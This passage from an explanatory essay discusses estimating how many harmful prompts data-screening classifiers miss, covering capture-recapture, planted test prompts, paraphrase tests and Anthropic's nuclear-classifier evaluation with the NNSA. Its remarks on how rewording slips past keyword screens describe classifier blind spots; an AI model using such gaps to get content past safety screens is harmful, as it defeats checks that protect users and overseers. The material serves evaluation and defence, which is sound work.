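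When the screens tend to miss the same prompts, c is positive, the estimated total is too low, and the apparent recall is too high. If they tend to miss different prompts, the estimated total is too high and the apparent recall is too low. If the data also contained 1,000 harmful prompts that neither screen could detect, the counts of 450, 425 and 415 and the apparent recall of 99.8% would stay the same, but true recall would fall to 31%.

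More elaborate versions use the number of items found only once and the number found repeatedly. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses one such version to decide when lawyers or researchers can stop looking for relevant documents, and reports good results in simulations. But an item that no search can find still doesn't affect the counts.

The independence assumption holds if the second "catch" is a random sample that people read, but that is ordinary sampling and takes the same amount of reading. For two automatic screens, capture-recapture is more useful as a warning. A high estimate of missed prompts probably means that many were missed, but a low estimate is little evidence that few were.

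### Planting harmful prompts

A developer can also add known harmful prompts to the data before screening and count how many the screens flag. These planted prompts can reveal software faults on the day they occur, such as an update that breaks the matching of capital letters or a system that counts a classifier's failure to answer as "safe". They take little work to check because nobody has to search for them. The developer must remove them all before training.

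Held-out paraphrases test whether the screens depend on particular wording. The developer takes harmful prompts that weren't used to build the screens and has someone reword them. If the instructions forbid every listed term, the keyword screen will catch none of the paraphrases, so the test measures only whether the classifier catches what the list misses. Paraphrases written naturally by someone who has never seen the list give a better idea of how well it catches new wording.

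Both tests measure recall only on the kinds of prompt that somebody thought to write. Suppose those kinds make up 80% of a dataset's harmful prompts, and the screens catch 95% of them but only 40% of the rest. Overall recall is 84%, but a test with planted prompts would estimate it at about 95%. Planting ten times as many prompts would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 84%. This weakness is worse in a test that reuses the keyword list's own sources.

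Anthropic tested its nuclear-weapons classifier this way with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The agency could not share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some harmless. The agency checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

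Overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and by the rule of three the false positive rate could be almost 4%. Anthropic also repeatedly refined the classifier after feedback from the agency, so the final scores may partly reflect tuning to similar prompts.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on real conversations with its model Claude, which it describes as "more complex and surprising" than the test data. The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, for example. It also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. Such prompts are a better test than ones written by people who know the classifier, but they were deliberately concerning and may have been easier to spot than a real user's. Anthropic could find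 the false alarms by checking the flagged conversations, but to estimate how many harmful conversations the classifier missed, someone would have to read a sample of the unflagged ones.
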